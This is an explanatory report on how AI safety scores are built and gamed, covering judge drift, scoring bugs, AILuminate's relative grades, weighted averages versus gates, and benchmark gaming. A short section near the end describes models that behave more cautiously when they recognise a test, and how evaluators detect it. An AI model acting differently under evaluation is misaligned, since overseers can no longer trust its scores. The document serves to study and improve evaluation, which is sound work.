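A score can also change because the scoring tool changed while the system stayed the same. One example is the Perspective API, a Google service that rates how toxic text is from 0 to 1. In 2020 researchers used it to score RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 prompts from the web, and counted anything above 0.5 as toxic. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored the same text in February 2023, and the number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676 (*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, 2023).

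They then rescored the stored outputs of 37 models on HELM, Stanford's general leaderboard for language models. HELM had been running for only about six months and had scored each model when the model joined. The main toxicity measure, the share of outputs rated toxic, changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 went from 0.107 to 0.090 and rose from 35th place to 23rd. If HELM had set a limit of 0.10, text-curie-001 and one other model would have gone from fail to pass although their outputs were unchanged. Another model, text-davinci-002, kept its value of 0.101 but dropped three places.

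The newer toxicity scores may well be better, because Perspective's developers retrain it to correct weaknesses and biases, and because people's views of what is toxic change. An organisation that freezes its judge keeps scores comparable but also keeps the judge's known faults. But Perspective's users often got no notice of an update, so they could not choose between comparable scores and an updated judge.

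Judges built on commercial language models carry the same risk. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) describes an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew within four days because it had given too much weight to users' short-term approval. The model was called GPT-4o throughout, so users couldn't tell which version they had. An evaluator who used it as a judge that week could have recorded the correct name without knowing which version did the scoring. *ROSE* (2026), a method for judging database queries written by AI, reports every score with the judge model's name and release month.

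Scoring bugs and their fixes can change scores more than retraining does. *Rewarding Success as Risk* (Jiang, 2026) audited VLA-Arena, a leaderboard that adds up a safety cost for robot-control models, where lower is safer. An older version of its scoring program checked whether objects had fallen by comparing them with the wrong starting positions. When Jiang ran it on a robot that never moved, it reported a fall in 87% of trials with teapots and in all 1,950 trials with the objects in another set of tasks. A newer version reported none in 5,720 trials.

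The older version of the scoring program added cost for falls only when the robot completed its task, so more capable models received higher costs. Jiang scored the same recorded runs of two models with both versions. The average cost was 6.36 for π0 and 3.92 for SmolVLA with the older version, and 1.08 and 15.3 with the newer one. With a limit of 5, only SmolVLA would pass under the older version and only π0 under the newer one. Jiang doesn't accept either order as a safety ranking. The developers had described the update as a non-breaking bug fix, and 26 of the leaderboard's 30 entries are consistent with the older version.

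Changes to the test questions have similar effects. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of language models on Australian clinical policy, had six releases between July and October 2026. Two changed how some questions were scored, and a third corrected an answer to match the current guideline for acute rheumatic fever. According to its release notes, scores are comparable only within a version, or with later versions that only added models.

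An automated judge's error rates can also vary with the material it judges, even when the judge itself stays the same. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) checked its judge against human labels on 859 responses to jailbreak attempts. The judge missed 16.4% of the violating responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the acceptable ones. In the full benchmark, however, it flagged only 18.65% of responses to attacks. With the same false-alarm rate, it would have flagged at least 37.9%, even if every response had been acceptable. Its false-alarm rate was therefore almost certainly much lower in the full benchmark, probably because more of the responses were plain refusals, which are easy to judge. An evaluator therefore can't measure a judge's error rates once and use them to correct scores everywhere.

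### How AILuminate turns violations into grades

MLCommons, a non-profit association that runs AI benchmarks, grades chat systems with a benchmark called AILuminate. Its scale combines one absolute threshold with several relative ones. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILUMINATE*, describe the procedure for version 1.0:

1. The system answers prompts covering 12 hazards, from violent crime to unqualified medical or financial advice.
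2. A group of judge models marks each response as violating or not. The system's score S is the percentage that violate, so lower is better.
3. MLCommons finds the two safest "accessible" systems, meaning those with fairly open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters. The worse score of the two becomes the reference, S_ref.
4. The system's relative score is S* = S / S_ref.
5. The two scores determine the grade.

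| Grade | Condition | Violations allowed if the reference has 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | S is at most 0.1% | up to 0.1% |
| Very Good | S* is at most 0.5 | up to 1% |
| Good | S* is between 0.5 and 1.5 | 1% to 3% |
| Fair | S* is from 1.5 to just under 3 | 3% to 6% |
| Poor | S* is 3 or more | 6% or more |

Only Excellent has a fixed meaning. Ghosh and colleagues set it beyond what systems could then achieve, to encourage progress, and none of the 15 systems in the MLCommons results for English reached it. The other four grades depend on the reference's violation rate. A system with a 2.5% violation rate is Good while the reference rate is 2%. If better small models bring the reference rate down to 1%, the same system is Fair, and at 0.8% it is Poor. If the reference rate reached 0.2%, the Very Good grade would disappear, because any system with less than half that rate would already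 be Excellent.

Ghosh and colleagues expect the reference to improve, raising the standard for everyone. New grades then stay hard to earn, but old ones become outdated, so every grade needs a date.

MLCommons also uses a separate reference for each hazard, so the same grade can correspond to very different failure rates. In the jailbreak benchmark, systems gave violating responses to 1.56% of plain requests about violent crime and 20.31% of those about sexual content. If the references had those rates, a system could be graded Good with violation rates of 2.3% on violent crime and 30% on sexual content.

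The safety benchmark and the standard behind it have reached version 1.4. The new standard has judges decide separately whether a response treats harmful behaviour as acceptable and whether it gives practical help, and for most hazards a top mark on either counts as a violation. The jailbreak benchmark, published in October 2026, uses this standard and the same five grades. It also counts larger models, up to about 31 billion parameters, as accessible. A grade of Good in 2026 therefore rests on a different reference, judge and set of questions than it did in 2024. Maple and colleagues warn against interpreting score changes between such versions as progress. The average rise in unsafe responses under attack was 19.8 percentage points in version 0.5 of the jailbreak benchmark and 7.57 in version 1.0, but the systems, prompts, attacks and judge had all changed.

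The jailbreak benchmark's reference comes from only three accessible systems, and adding one more could change it. Suppose the three have violation rates of 8%, 12% and 20%. The reference is the second-best rate, 12%. If a fourth system joins with 5%, the reference becomes 8%, and a system with 16% falls from Good to Fair.

Relative grades only partly protect against errors by the judge. Ghosh and colleagues argue that they largely do, since the same judge also scores the reference, but false alarms add a similar amount to both scores and so pull every ratio towards 1. This makes unsafe systems look better and safe ones look worse. Suppose a judge catches 84% of violations and wrongly flags 10% of acceptable responses. A reference with 10% real violations then scores 17.4%, and a system with 30% scores 32.2%. The real ratio is 3.0, which is Poor, but the measured ratio is 1.85, which is Fair.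 The absolute threshold is affected even more, because with this judge a system that never gave a violating response would score 10% and could not be Excellent.

The jailbreak benchmark also has too few prompts to test a 0.1% threshold. Each system answers 264 prompts with no attack applied, so a single violation gives a rate of 0.38%. A system must therefore have no violations to score Excellent on that part, and a system with a true violation rate of about 1.1% would have none one time in twenty.

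### Absolute and relative pass marks

An absolute pass mark limits a system's failure rate, and a relative one limits that rate in comparison with other systems. Suppose a buyer can require either at most 3% violations or at most 1.5 times a reference system's rate. If the reference system starts with a 2% violation rate, both rules initially set the same limit.

| Situation | System | Reference | Absolute rule | Relative rule |
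|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2% | 2% | pass | pass |
| Small models improve | 2% | 1% | pass | fail |
| A new attack doubles real violations | 4% | 4% | fail | pass |
| A stricter judge doubles recorded violations | 4% | 4% | fail | pass |

The relative rule keeps the buyer from accepting an outdated product when better ones are available, and the absolute rule protects users when every product is unsafe. A relative rule alone would let the system pass after the new attack, because its competitors got worse too.

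The last two rows contain the same numbers but require different verdicts. The absolute rule is right after the new attack, since users face twice the danger, while the relative rule is right after the change of judge, since no system behaves differently. Neither rule distinguishes the two cases, but an evaluator who has kept old responses can do so by scoring them again, as Pozzobon and colleagues did for HELM. If the scores of the old responses have also changed, the judge has changed.

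The jailbreak benchmark instead measures the reference on plain requests only, and uses that figure to grade systems both with and without attacks. If the reference stays at 2% while attacks raise a system's rate to 4%, the system's ratio is 2.0 and its grade drops from Good to Fair. An attack that weakens every system can therefore lower every grade.

An evaluator could keep a relative pass mark from moving by never updating the reference, but the mark would become easier to pass as systems improved. For example, actual deaths were 73% of the number EuroSCORE predicted at the start of the study and 37% at the end. If hospitals had been graded against those predictions on AILuminate's scale, the average hospital would have risen from Good to Very Good. Some of that improvement was real, since fewer patients died, but the grade would no longer have separated good hospitals from average ones.

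An organisation should base its decision to deploy a system mainly on an absolute limit on the failure rate, because the people the system harms are no better off if its competitors are equally dangerous. The organisation can derive the limit from its own stakes and volume. If it can tolerate five serious failures a month and expects 100,000 relevant requests in that time, the limit is 0.005%. When no available system meets the limit, a relative grade can identify the safest one, but the organisation still has to add safeguards, reduce the volume or decide not to deploy.

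## Can a good total hide a failed safety requirement?

Yes. Under the weights and pass mark of the running example, an assistant can obey every planted instruction and still pass if it gets full marks on the other two metrics:

0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.80

A weighted average is a form of compensatory aggregation, so a high value on one metric can offset a low value on another. Designers can limit this by raising the pass mark, combining the metrics differently, or setting a gate on a single metric.

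### How high the pass mark would have to be

A system that scores 0 on metric i can total at most 1 − wᵢ, which it gets by scoring 1 on everything else. A pass mark τ is therefore sure to fail every system with a complete failure on any one metric only if

τ > 1 − w_min

where w_min is the smallest weight. In the running example the pass mark would have to be above 0.80, so a pass mark of exactly 0.80 just misses.

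The pass mark needed to rule out a zero on any metric rises as designers add metrics. With equal weights, it must be above 0.67 for three metrics, 0.80 for five, 0.90 for ten and 0.95 for twenty. It must be higher if the weights are unequal, because the smallest weight is then less than an equal share. In the Future of Life Institute's index, one indicator can make up as little as 1/60 of the total, so a company would need more than 98% of the maximum before readers could rule out a zero on any indicator.

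Such a high pass mark also rejects systems that do fairly well on everything. With ten equal weights, a system that scores 0.90 on every metric gets the same total as a system with nine perfect scores and a zero, so no pass mark can accept the first and reject the second.

The pass mark must be even higher to catch partial failures. To guarantee a value of at least m on metric i, it must be at least 1 − wᵢ(1 − m). Guaranteeing a resistance of at least 0.70 to planted instructions therefore requires a pass mark of at least 1 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.94, and a system that scored 0.93 on all three metrics would fail.

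### Geometric and harmonic means

Other averages penalise a low value more heavily. The table applies four rules to Systems A and B. The last column gives the lowest resistance to planted instructions that still allows a system to reach 0.80 if it has full marks on the other two metrics.

| Rule | Formula | System A | System B | Lowest resistance that can pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | Σ wᵢxᵢ | 0.825 | 0.795 | 0 |
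| Weighted geometric mean | Π xᵢ^wᵢ | 0.786 | 0.794 | 0.33 |
| Weighted harmonic mean | 1 / Σ(wᵢ/xᵢ) | 0.735 | 0.793 | 0.44 |
| Minimum | min xᵢ | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

(Π means the terms are multiplied together.) B overtakes A under every rule except the weighted average, because under the other rules the trade-off between metrics depends on the system's scores. In the weighted average, it always takes 2.5 points of resistance to offset one lost point of refusal. In the geometric mean, at A's current scores, it takes (0.5/0.95) / (0.2/0.40) = 1.05 points, because an extra point of resistance raises the total more when resistance is as low as A's.

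Neither system reaches 0.80 under any of the three stricter rules. These rules never give a higher total than the weighted average, so switching to one of them while keeping the old pass mark also makes the test harder.

*A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) overstates the protection its geometric mean provides by calling it "non-compensatory". A zero brings the total to zero, but a system can still pass at 0.80 with a resistance of 0.33, and the protection weakens as weights shrink. If resistance had a weight of 0.05, a system with full marks elsewhere could pass while ignoring just over 1% of planted instructions, since 0.8^20 = 0.012. Bousetouane (2026), in *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith*, uses a geometric mean to score how ready AI agents are for deployment, and more accurately describes compensation as "limited, not eliminated".

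Programs usually calculate a geometric mean with logarithms, and zero has no logarithm, so designers replace a zero score with a tiny positive number called a floor. The choice of floor can then determine the overall score. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, rescored a GPT-5 profile of ten abilities that included a zero for storing long-term memories. The profile got 58% by the ordinary average, 16% by the geometric mean and 0% by the harmonic mean. The geometric mean would have been 0% without Fourati's floor of one in a million, and 8% with a floor a thousand times lower, because dividing one of ten scores by 1,000 divides their geometric mean by 1,000^(1/10), or about 2.

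Min-max normalisation also gives the worst performer in a group a score of exactly 0, even if the whole group did well. Wong and colleagues avoid zeros by setting a floor of 10⁻⁹, but with three equal weights the worst performer on any metric still can't get a geometric mean above 0.001. The geometric mean therefore suits metrics where zero means complete failure, such as the share of planted instructions resisted. It is unsuitable for standardised metrics, because half of their values are typically negative.

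The harmonic mean works well when a system can reduce either of two errors by making more of the other. HiveTrace uses it on a leaderboard of safety filters to combine the share of harmful content caught with the share of safe content let through. A filter that blocks everything gets 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.5.

### The weakest metric as the score

Using the lowest score as the overall score prevents high scores from compensating for a low one. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) used a system's lowest grade on seven hazards as its overall grade, to reduce the risk of overstating safety. Baweja's maturity levels for positioning equipment follow the same principle and are set mainly by the lowest sub-score.

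The drawback is that the minimum ignores every result except the weakest. Five of the 13 systems that MLCommons tested got the worst overall grade, although only three of them had the worst grade on every hazard. A developer who improved a system's results on every hazard except the weakest would see no change in its overall grade.

By version 1.0, MLCommons had switched to a compensatory rule. Ghosh and colleagues base the overall grade on the share of all responses that are violations, with prompts spread evenly over the hazards. Suppose the reference system violates on 2% of prompts for each of the 12 hazards. A system that violates on 12% of prompts for one hazard and never on the others has an overall rate of 1%. It is graded Very Good overall but Poor on that hazard. MLCommons also publishes the hazard grades, so a careful reader can find the failure. But Ghosh and colleagues created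 the overall grade for non-technical users making a yes-or-no decision, who seem the least likely to check the hazard grades.

A "worst-case" score can also hide failures. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026), the worst-case setting takes a model's lowest score on each test item across several conditions, then averages those minimums. If a model's lowest score was 0 on one item in twenty and 100 on the rest, its worst-case score would be 95.

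It isn't clear that the minimum predicts safety better than milder rules. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades audits of AI agents on three axes and compares ways of combining the grades. For all 64 possible combinations, it calculated the rank correlation between each rule's score and the share of faults that the audit would detect. The correlation was 0.88 for the product of the grades, 0.86 for the minimum, 0.78 for the mean and 0.73 for a weighted sum. (The product ranks audits exactly as an equal-weight geometric mean would.) For the hardest type of fault, the product, minimum and mean were nearly level, at 0.71, 0.69 and 0.68. Whether any grade was zero mattered much more. Audits with a zero detected 1.3% of the hardest faults on average, compared with 30.7% for the rest.

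### Gates, with the average kept for comparison

Gates let a designer treat a few requirements as absolute and still compare systems on everything else. Car safety ratings work this way. Euro NCAP's *Overall Assessment Protocol* (2026) scores cars on safe driving, crash avoidance, crash protection and post-crash safety. A car needs at least 80% in each area for five stars, and at least 40% in each for one star (with lower limits for crash avoidance in 2026 and for safe driving in 2026 and 2027). Euro NCAP also calculates a weighted average, with weights of 20%, 20%, 50% and 10%, but uses it only to name the best cars of the year. A car with full marks in the first three areas and none in post-crash safety would average 90% and get no stars.

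*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* combines gates and an average in one rule. A system passes if

S ≥ τ and U_g ≤ η_g for every gate g

where η_g is the highest error rate allowed on gate g, and U_g is an upper confidence bound on the system's error rate. Using a bound instead of the measured rate means that a system can't pass just because the test was too small to find its errors.

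Bousetouane builds gates into the score itself. If an agent breaks a hard rule, for example by misusing its tools, the program caps the total just below the level at which a reviewer could approve the agent. Anyone who sees only the number therefore still sees a failing one. However, the cap hides how well the agent did otherwise, so the uncapped score is worth publishing beside it.

In the running example, System A would fail a gate of 0.70 on resistance to planted instructions, and System B would pass it. B's average is 0.795, so if the organisation also kept its pass mark of 0.80, neither system would pass overall. The organisation would have to decide whether the average is a second requirement or only a way to rank the systems that meet the gates.

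### When a score and a set of gates agree

Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, worked out when a weighted score makes the same decisions as a set of gates. The paper deals with decisions about single actions by an AI agent. Each detector reports a problem (mᵢ = 1) or no problem (mᵢ = 0). The gates refuse the action if any detector reports a problem, and the score refuses it if

Σ wᵢmᵢ ≥ t

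Suppose each detector is the only one to report a problem in at least one case. Then the two rules agree on every case if and only if t is above zero and no greater than the smallest weight. If t is no greater than the smallest weight, any single report is enough for a refusal. If t is greater than some weight wⱼ, the score allows an action when only detector j reports a problem. This is the earlier condition on the pass mark, restated in terms of risk instead of safety.

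A weighted score that meets the condition is equivalent to a set of gates, because the sizes of the weights no longer affect any decision. This equivalence also requires yes-or-no signals. If the metrics vary between 0 and 1, a pass mark just above 0.80 in the running example would reject a resistance of zero but not a resistance of 0.40.

Zabolotnii tested the rules on constructed cases, using weights and a threshold from a software vendor's published example. The smallest weight was 0.25 and the threshold was 0.6, far outside the safe range, and the score let through 56 of 63 cases it should have blocked. With weights and a threshold tuned in hindsight, the score matched the gates on every case. The settings therefore caused the failures, and a weighted sum can work as well as gates if its designer chooses the weights and threshold with this condition in mind.

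On new cases from an independent source, the gates and the tuned score both let through the same 35 of 79, because no detector reported the fault. Both rules still missed 16 of 62 after excluding test artefacts and faults that the detectors were never meant to catch. No way of combining results can make up for a hazard that nobody measures. Bousetouane's index blocks an agent when evidence on a required dimension is missing, but this can't help with a hazard that the designer left off the list of requirements.

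### What gates cost

Each gate is a fixed threshold, so it can become outdated in every way a pass mark can. A designer who replaces one pass mark with ten gates must justify ten thresholds, and should base each one on the consequences of errors in the deployment.

Measurement noise matters more for a gate than for an average. Suppose a system's true score is 0.85 on each of ten metrics, every gate is at 0.80, and each test has 100 independent items. On any one test, the system has a 6.6% chance of scoring below 0.80 through bad luck. The chance that it fails at least one of the ten gates is

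1 − (1 − 0.066)^10 ≈ 0.50

A system that meets every requirement would therefore fail about half the time. The average of the ten results would fall below 0.80 less than once in 10,000 tries, because high and low results mostly cancel out. Using the minimum as the score has the same weakness as gates, because this system's lowest measured result would average about 0.79.

Larger tests are the best way to reduce false failures. With 400 items per test, the chance of a false failure on any of the ten gates drops to about 3%. But larger tests are more expensive. Medical researchers face the same choice when a treatment has several outcomes, and *Decision-making with multiple correlated binary outcomes in clinical trials* (2019) found that a compensatory rule consistently needed fewer observations than a rule requiring success on every outcome.

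Confidence bounds protect against unsafe systems that pass by luck, but they also make safe systems fail more often. To show with 95% confidence that its true score is above 0.80, a system has to get at least 87 of 100 items right. A system with a true score of 0.85 would pass even one such gate only about a third of the time. Strict gates also need very large tests. Showing an error rate below 0.1% at the same confidence level takes about 3,000 trials without a failure for a single gate. If an evaluator wants 95% confidence in ten such gates jointly and divides the allowed risk of error equally, each gate needs about 5,300.

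Euro NCAP lets a car that is up to five points short of the limit in one area use surplus points from a neighbouring area, though post-crash safety is excluded. It introduced this rule mainly to make the ratings more stable. An AI evaluator could also soften its limits, for example by retesting any system that scores within the margin of error of a gate. The retest should use new items and count the results of both tests. Otherwise, a developer could keep retesting until the system passed by chance.

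Requiring systems to pass many gates can also reject nearly all of them, even without noise. If 70% of systems meet each of ten requirements and the requirements are unrelated, fewer than 3% meet them all. More pass if systems that meet one requirement tend to meet the others. But systems that refuse more harmful requests tend to refuse more harmless ones too, so strict gates on both refusal and over-refusal may leave no system to choose from. Zabolotnii points out that a rule that blocks whenever a check fails can itself do harm by delaying care or denying people a service.

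The hardest objection to a gate is that it can reject the safer system. For the public chat assistant described earlier, System A had an expected harm of 17,500 units a month and System B 20,500. A gate of 0.70 on planted instructions would reject System A and accept System B, which is expected to do more harm by the organisation's own estimates. If harms add up, a good score on one test should be able to offset a bad score on another, and the right rule is a weighted average with weights based on expected harm.

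To defend the gate for the chat assistant, its designer needs a reason that the estimates leave out, such as a legal duty to protect users' files. Another reason is that attackers respond to weakness. If A attracted over 25% more planted instructions than estimated and B did not, A would become more harmful than B. The gate is much easier to defend for the email agent, because B already has the lower expected harm there, and the gate stops anyone who mistakenly applies the chat assistant's weights from choosing A.

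## How can a score with known, fixed weights be gamed?

A developer who knows the weights can work on whatever raises the total with the least effort, and stop as soon as the system passes. Raising the score this way also reduces harm, and so isn't gaming, if the weights match the expected harm in a deployment, the metrics reflect real behaviour and the formula omits nothing important. The score becomes easy to game when any of these conditions fails.

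### Where the effort goes

Suppose a developer values one unit of score at v, and raising metric i by one unit costs cᵢ at its current level. Work on metric i is worthwhile as long as

v × wᵢ > cᵢ

A developer who knows the weights starts with the component that raises the composite score most for the least effort. This is the one with the largest wᵢ / cᵢ, where wᵢ is the component's weight and cᵢ is the effort needed to raise it by one point. As the easy fixes run out, cᵢ rises, and the developer stops when v·wᵢ = cᵢ, where v is the value to the developer of one more point on the composite score. For a developer who only needs to pass, v drops to zero at the pass mark, so there is no reason to improve the score further.

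System B, from the first example, scored 0.795 and needs 0.005 more. The table shows what one extra point (0.01) on each metric would do. The last column uses the earlier harm estimates for the email agent.

| Metric | Gain in score per point | Points B needs to pass | Monthly harm avoided per point, email agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of harmful requests | 0.005 | 1 | 300 |
| Answering of harmless requests | 0.003 | 1.7 | 200 |
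| Resistance to planted instructions | 0.002 | 2.5 | 500 |

If raising any metric by a point takes the same effort, B's developer will raise refusal from 0.80 to 0.81 and pass. Raising resistance by a point instead would have avoided more harm, but B would still have failed. The developer would work on resistance only if raising it by a point took less than 0.4 times the effort of raising refusal by a point.

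System A from the first example would still pass if its resistance fell from 0.40 to 0.275. In the email deployment, that fall would add 6,250 units of harm a month. The developer could cause it without meaning to, by no longer updating the system's defences while attackers improve, or by removing a filter that slows the product down.

Economists have studied this problem in employment contracts. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled a worker with several tasks whose employer can measure only some of them. As in the rule above, the worker puts effort into each task until the extra pay only just makes up for the extra effort. Their best-known example is paying teachers by their students' test scores. Critics of such schemes expect teachers to spend less time encouraging curiosity and teaching writing, because the tests cover only basic skills.

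With one measured task, one unmeasured task and no measurement error, the best reward for the measured task is

α = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the employer's benefits from one more unit of effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. C₁₂ / C₂₂ is the effort that the worker withdraws from the unmeasured task for each unit added to the measured one. If measured work is worth 100 a unit, and each unit displaces half a unit of unmeasured work worth 80 a unit, the reward should be 60. If the unmeasured work is worth 200 a unit or more, the employer shouldn't reward the measured task at all. If the ratio is negative, more effort on the measured task leads the worker to put more into the unmeasured one too, and the reward should be above 100.

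Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that the best bonus can be zero even when the measured task is useful. For example, paying a builder any bonus for finishing on time does more harm than good if the job is worthless without care and attention to detail, which the contract can't measure. This result depends on the strong assumptions that the builder is willing to do some work without a bonus and finds effort on one task a perfect substitute for effort on the other.

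A developer trying to raise its score on a safety index that omits privacy could likewise move engineers from privacy work to refusal work. The effect is probably weaker than in the builder's case, because privacy law and customers' complaints still give the developer reasons to protect privacy, and not every engineer can do both jobs.

### Goodhart's law and the ways to game a score

Goodhart's law is usually stated as a warning that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several mechanisms behind it. In the paper's basic model, a regulator can't observe the true goal G, so it uses a pass mark c and accepts every case whose metric M is at least c.

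- Regressional: M equals G plus some error, so choosing high values of M also selects lucky errors.
- Extremal: strong selection pushes M into a range where its old relation to G no longer holds.
- Causal: someone acts to change M, and the action breaks its link with G. In the simplest case, which they call metric manipulation, M changes and G does not.
- Adversarial: another party with its own goals exploits any of these.

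Whenever a developer games an evaluator's score, the effect is adversarial, but the underlying mechanism varies.

| What the developer does | Example | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Moves effort to cheap, heavily weighted metrics | B gains a point of refusal, or A neglects planted instructions | Extremal, once systems have profiles that the weights were never meant for |
| Improves the test result only | Training on public test items | Causal |
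| | Reporting the best of several attempts | Regressional |
| Declares safeguards that nobody measures | Listing a filter that doesn't work | Causal |
| Supplies a system that behaves differently under test | More caution in the test than in use | Causal |

The damage done by selection depends on the size of the largest errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the model in which the metric M is the goal G plus an error. With normally distributed errors, Goodhart's law is very weak. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, enormous errors are more common than enormous differences in quality, and the metric and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scorers. Scores between 0 and 1 can't have unlimited errors, but something similar is plausible if a few developers train on the test and the rest don't, because the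 top systems would then mostly be those with large errors.

### Metrics that improve without safety work

The easiest metric to raise is one that rises whenever a model becomes more capable, because the developer wants a more capable model anyway. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, looked for such metrics among the safety benchmarks of the time. They combined 12 capability tests into one capability score per model, using the direction in which the models' results varied most. They then calculated the rank correlation between this score and each safety benchmark, scored so that higher meant safer.

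| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people tend to prefer | 0.79 |
| HarmBench with three kinds of jailbreak | Resists the jailbreak | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
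| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

About half of the benchmarks closely tracked capability. A score that put most of its weight on the first three benchmarks would have risen with each larger model, even as the models learned more that could help someone build a weapon. Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" to present such gains as progress on safety. The correlations with capability come from models that developers have long since replaced and could differ for newer ones, but a composite that gives most of its weight to benchmarks that closely track capability would still rise as models become more capable.

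The gains can be real, since a model that repeats fewer misconceptions is more truthful, whatever caused the change. But a buyer can't tell from the total whether the developer did any safety work that added to what a bigger model would have achieved by itself.

Developers can also report only the half of a benchmark that suits them. The social bias test BBQ has ambiguous questions and others with enough context to settle the answer. Scores on the ambiguous questions correlated at −0.37 with capability, and scores on the others at 0.77. BBQ includes the second kind for contrast, but Ren and colleagues name Google DeepMind as a developer that reported scores on it as a safety metric.

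### Repeated attempts and practice on the test

A developer can make a system more likely to pass by luck by submitting it several times and reporting only the best result. Suppose the refusal test has 400 independent items, B's true refusal rate is 0.80, and its other two results don't vary. B needs a measured rate of at least 0.81 to pass, and has a 33% chance of getting it in one attempt. If the developer submits five identical copies, each tested on fresh items, the chance that at least one passes is 87%.

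*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) documented this practice on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Chatbot Arena measures preference, not safety, but the incentives are much the same. The organisers let some companies test several private versions of a model and publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions shortly before it released Llama 4.

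To measure the benefit, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The margins of error for the identical copies were about ±21 points. If those are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would on average score roughly 20 points above its true level. Meta's versions were presumably not identical, so Meta could also select for real differences in what voters liked.

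The researchers then tested how much training on Chatbot Arena data helps. They trained three copies of a small model, each with a different share of that data, and compared them with Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site. Another language model judged the answers.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|
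| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while general knowledge, as measured by MMLU, stayed about the same or fell slightly. Singh and colleagues treat this as evidence of overfitting, which means learning the peculiarities of a test instead of the ability behind it. That is likely, but MMLU isn't a strong check because it consists of exam questions, and a model could become much better at real conversations without learning more facts. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, although the results for identical copies don't depend on anyone's interpretation.

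### Safeguards and figures that nobody checks

A score that gives credit for declared safeguards is even easier to raise. In the simulation from *How Stable Is a PNT Resilience Score?*, the simple receiver that declared every protective technique scored 0.69, twice as high as a more resilient design.

The U.S. News ranking of American universities shows what can happen when figures go unchecked. A survey of university leaders determines 20% of a university's score, and the rest depends on data that the university collects itself. Columbia University rose from 18th place in 1988 to joint 2nd in the 2022 ranking. *An Investigation of the Facts Behind Columbia's U.S. News Ranking* (Thaddeus, 2022), written by one of Columbia's own mathematics professors, compared the university's submissions with other records.

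| Metric | Weight | Columbia's figure | Thaddeus's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes with under 20 students | Part of 8% | 82.5% | 62.7% to 66.9% |
| Classes with 50 students or more | Part of 8% | 8.9% | 10.6% to 12.4% |
| Full-time faculty with the highest degree in their field | 3% | 100% | At most 96% |
| Faculty who are full-time | 1% | 96.5% | 74.1% |

The last gap comes almost entirely from part-time staff outside medicine. Columbia reported 173 of them to U.S. News and 1,662 to the government. Thaddeus also argues that Columbia's figure for spending on teaching included a substantial part of the $1.2 billion its medical centre spent on patients, and that its graduation results would be much worse if they included transfer students. Every discrepancy he found in the data on students and faculty favoured Columbia. This doesn't prove that anyone meant to deceive, since a university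 is also less likely to look for mistakes in figures that make it look good.

The Hill's *The scandal facing college ranking lists, explained* reports that Columbia admitted to providing faulty data and fell to 18th place. That rank isn't a corrected score. I Love the Upper West Side's *Following Controversy, Columbia Drops to No. 18 on U.S. News List* quotes U.S. News as saying it had no confidence in the data because Columbia had not met its requests for verification. Thaddeus called the new rank as meaningless as the old one.

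Accurate figures would not have removed the incentive problem. Columbia's undergraduate college had 69 full-time teachers without a doctorate or equivalent, one of them a Nobel Prize winner. Columbia could have replaced them all and truthfully reported 100%, but doing so would probably have made the university worse.

### Different behaviour under test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently from how it does in ordinary use. Its score then describes only its behaviour in the test, however carefully the evaluator chose the weights. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues studied whether an evaluator could detect this. They instructed models to be as cautious as possible on all or part of a test of harmful requests, and looked for unusual patterns in the answers. A model's answers don't fit its overall strictness if it refuses requests that most models answer but answers requests that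 most models refuse.

Their check caught at least 80% of the models that changed their behaviour on only part of the test, and wrongly flagged 10% of normal models. If one model in 20 behaved this way, about 30% of flags would be right, so a flag only justifies a closer look. Extra caution throughout the test is harder to detect because the answers resemble those of a model that is always strict. Detecting it requires earlier results from the same model. The researchers told the models how to behave, so the 80% detection rate doesn't measure how often models change their behaviour unprompted.

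### Hiding the items or the weights

Keeping test items private prevents developers from training on them directly. But an evaluator who tests a model through its developer's service has to send the items to the developer, who could store them. Singh and colleagues point out that companies running their own models on Chatbot Arena can collect every prompt those models receive.

New items help less if they resemble the old ones. Users write the questions on Chatbot Arena, yet 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that some models may have overfitted to the formats and subjects that are popular there.

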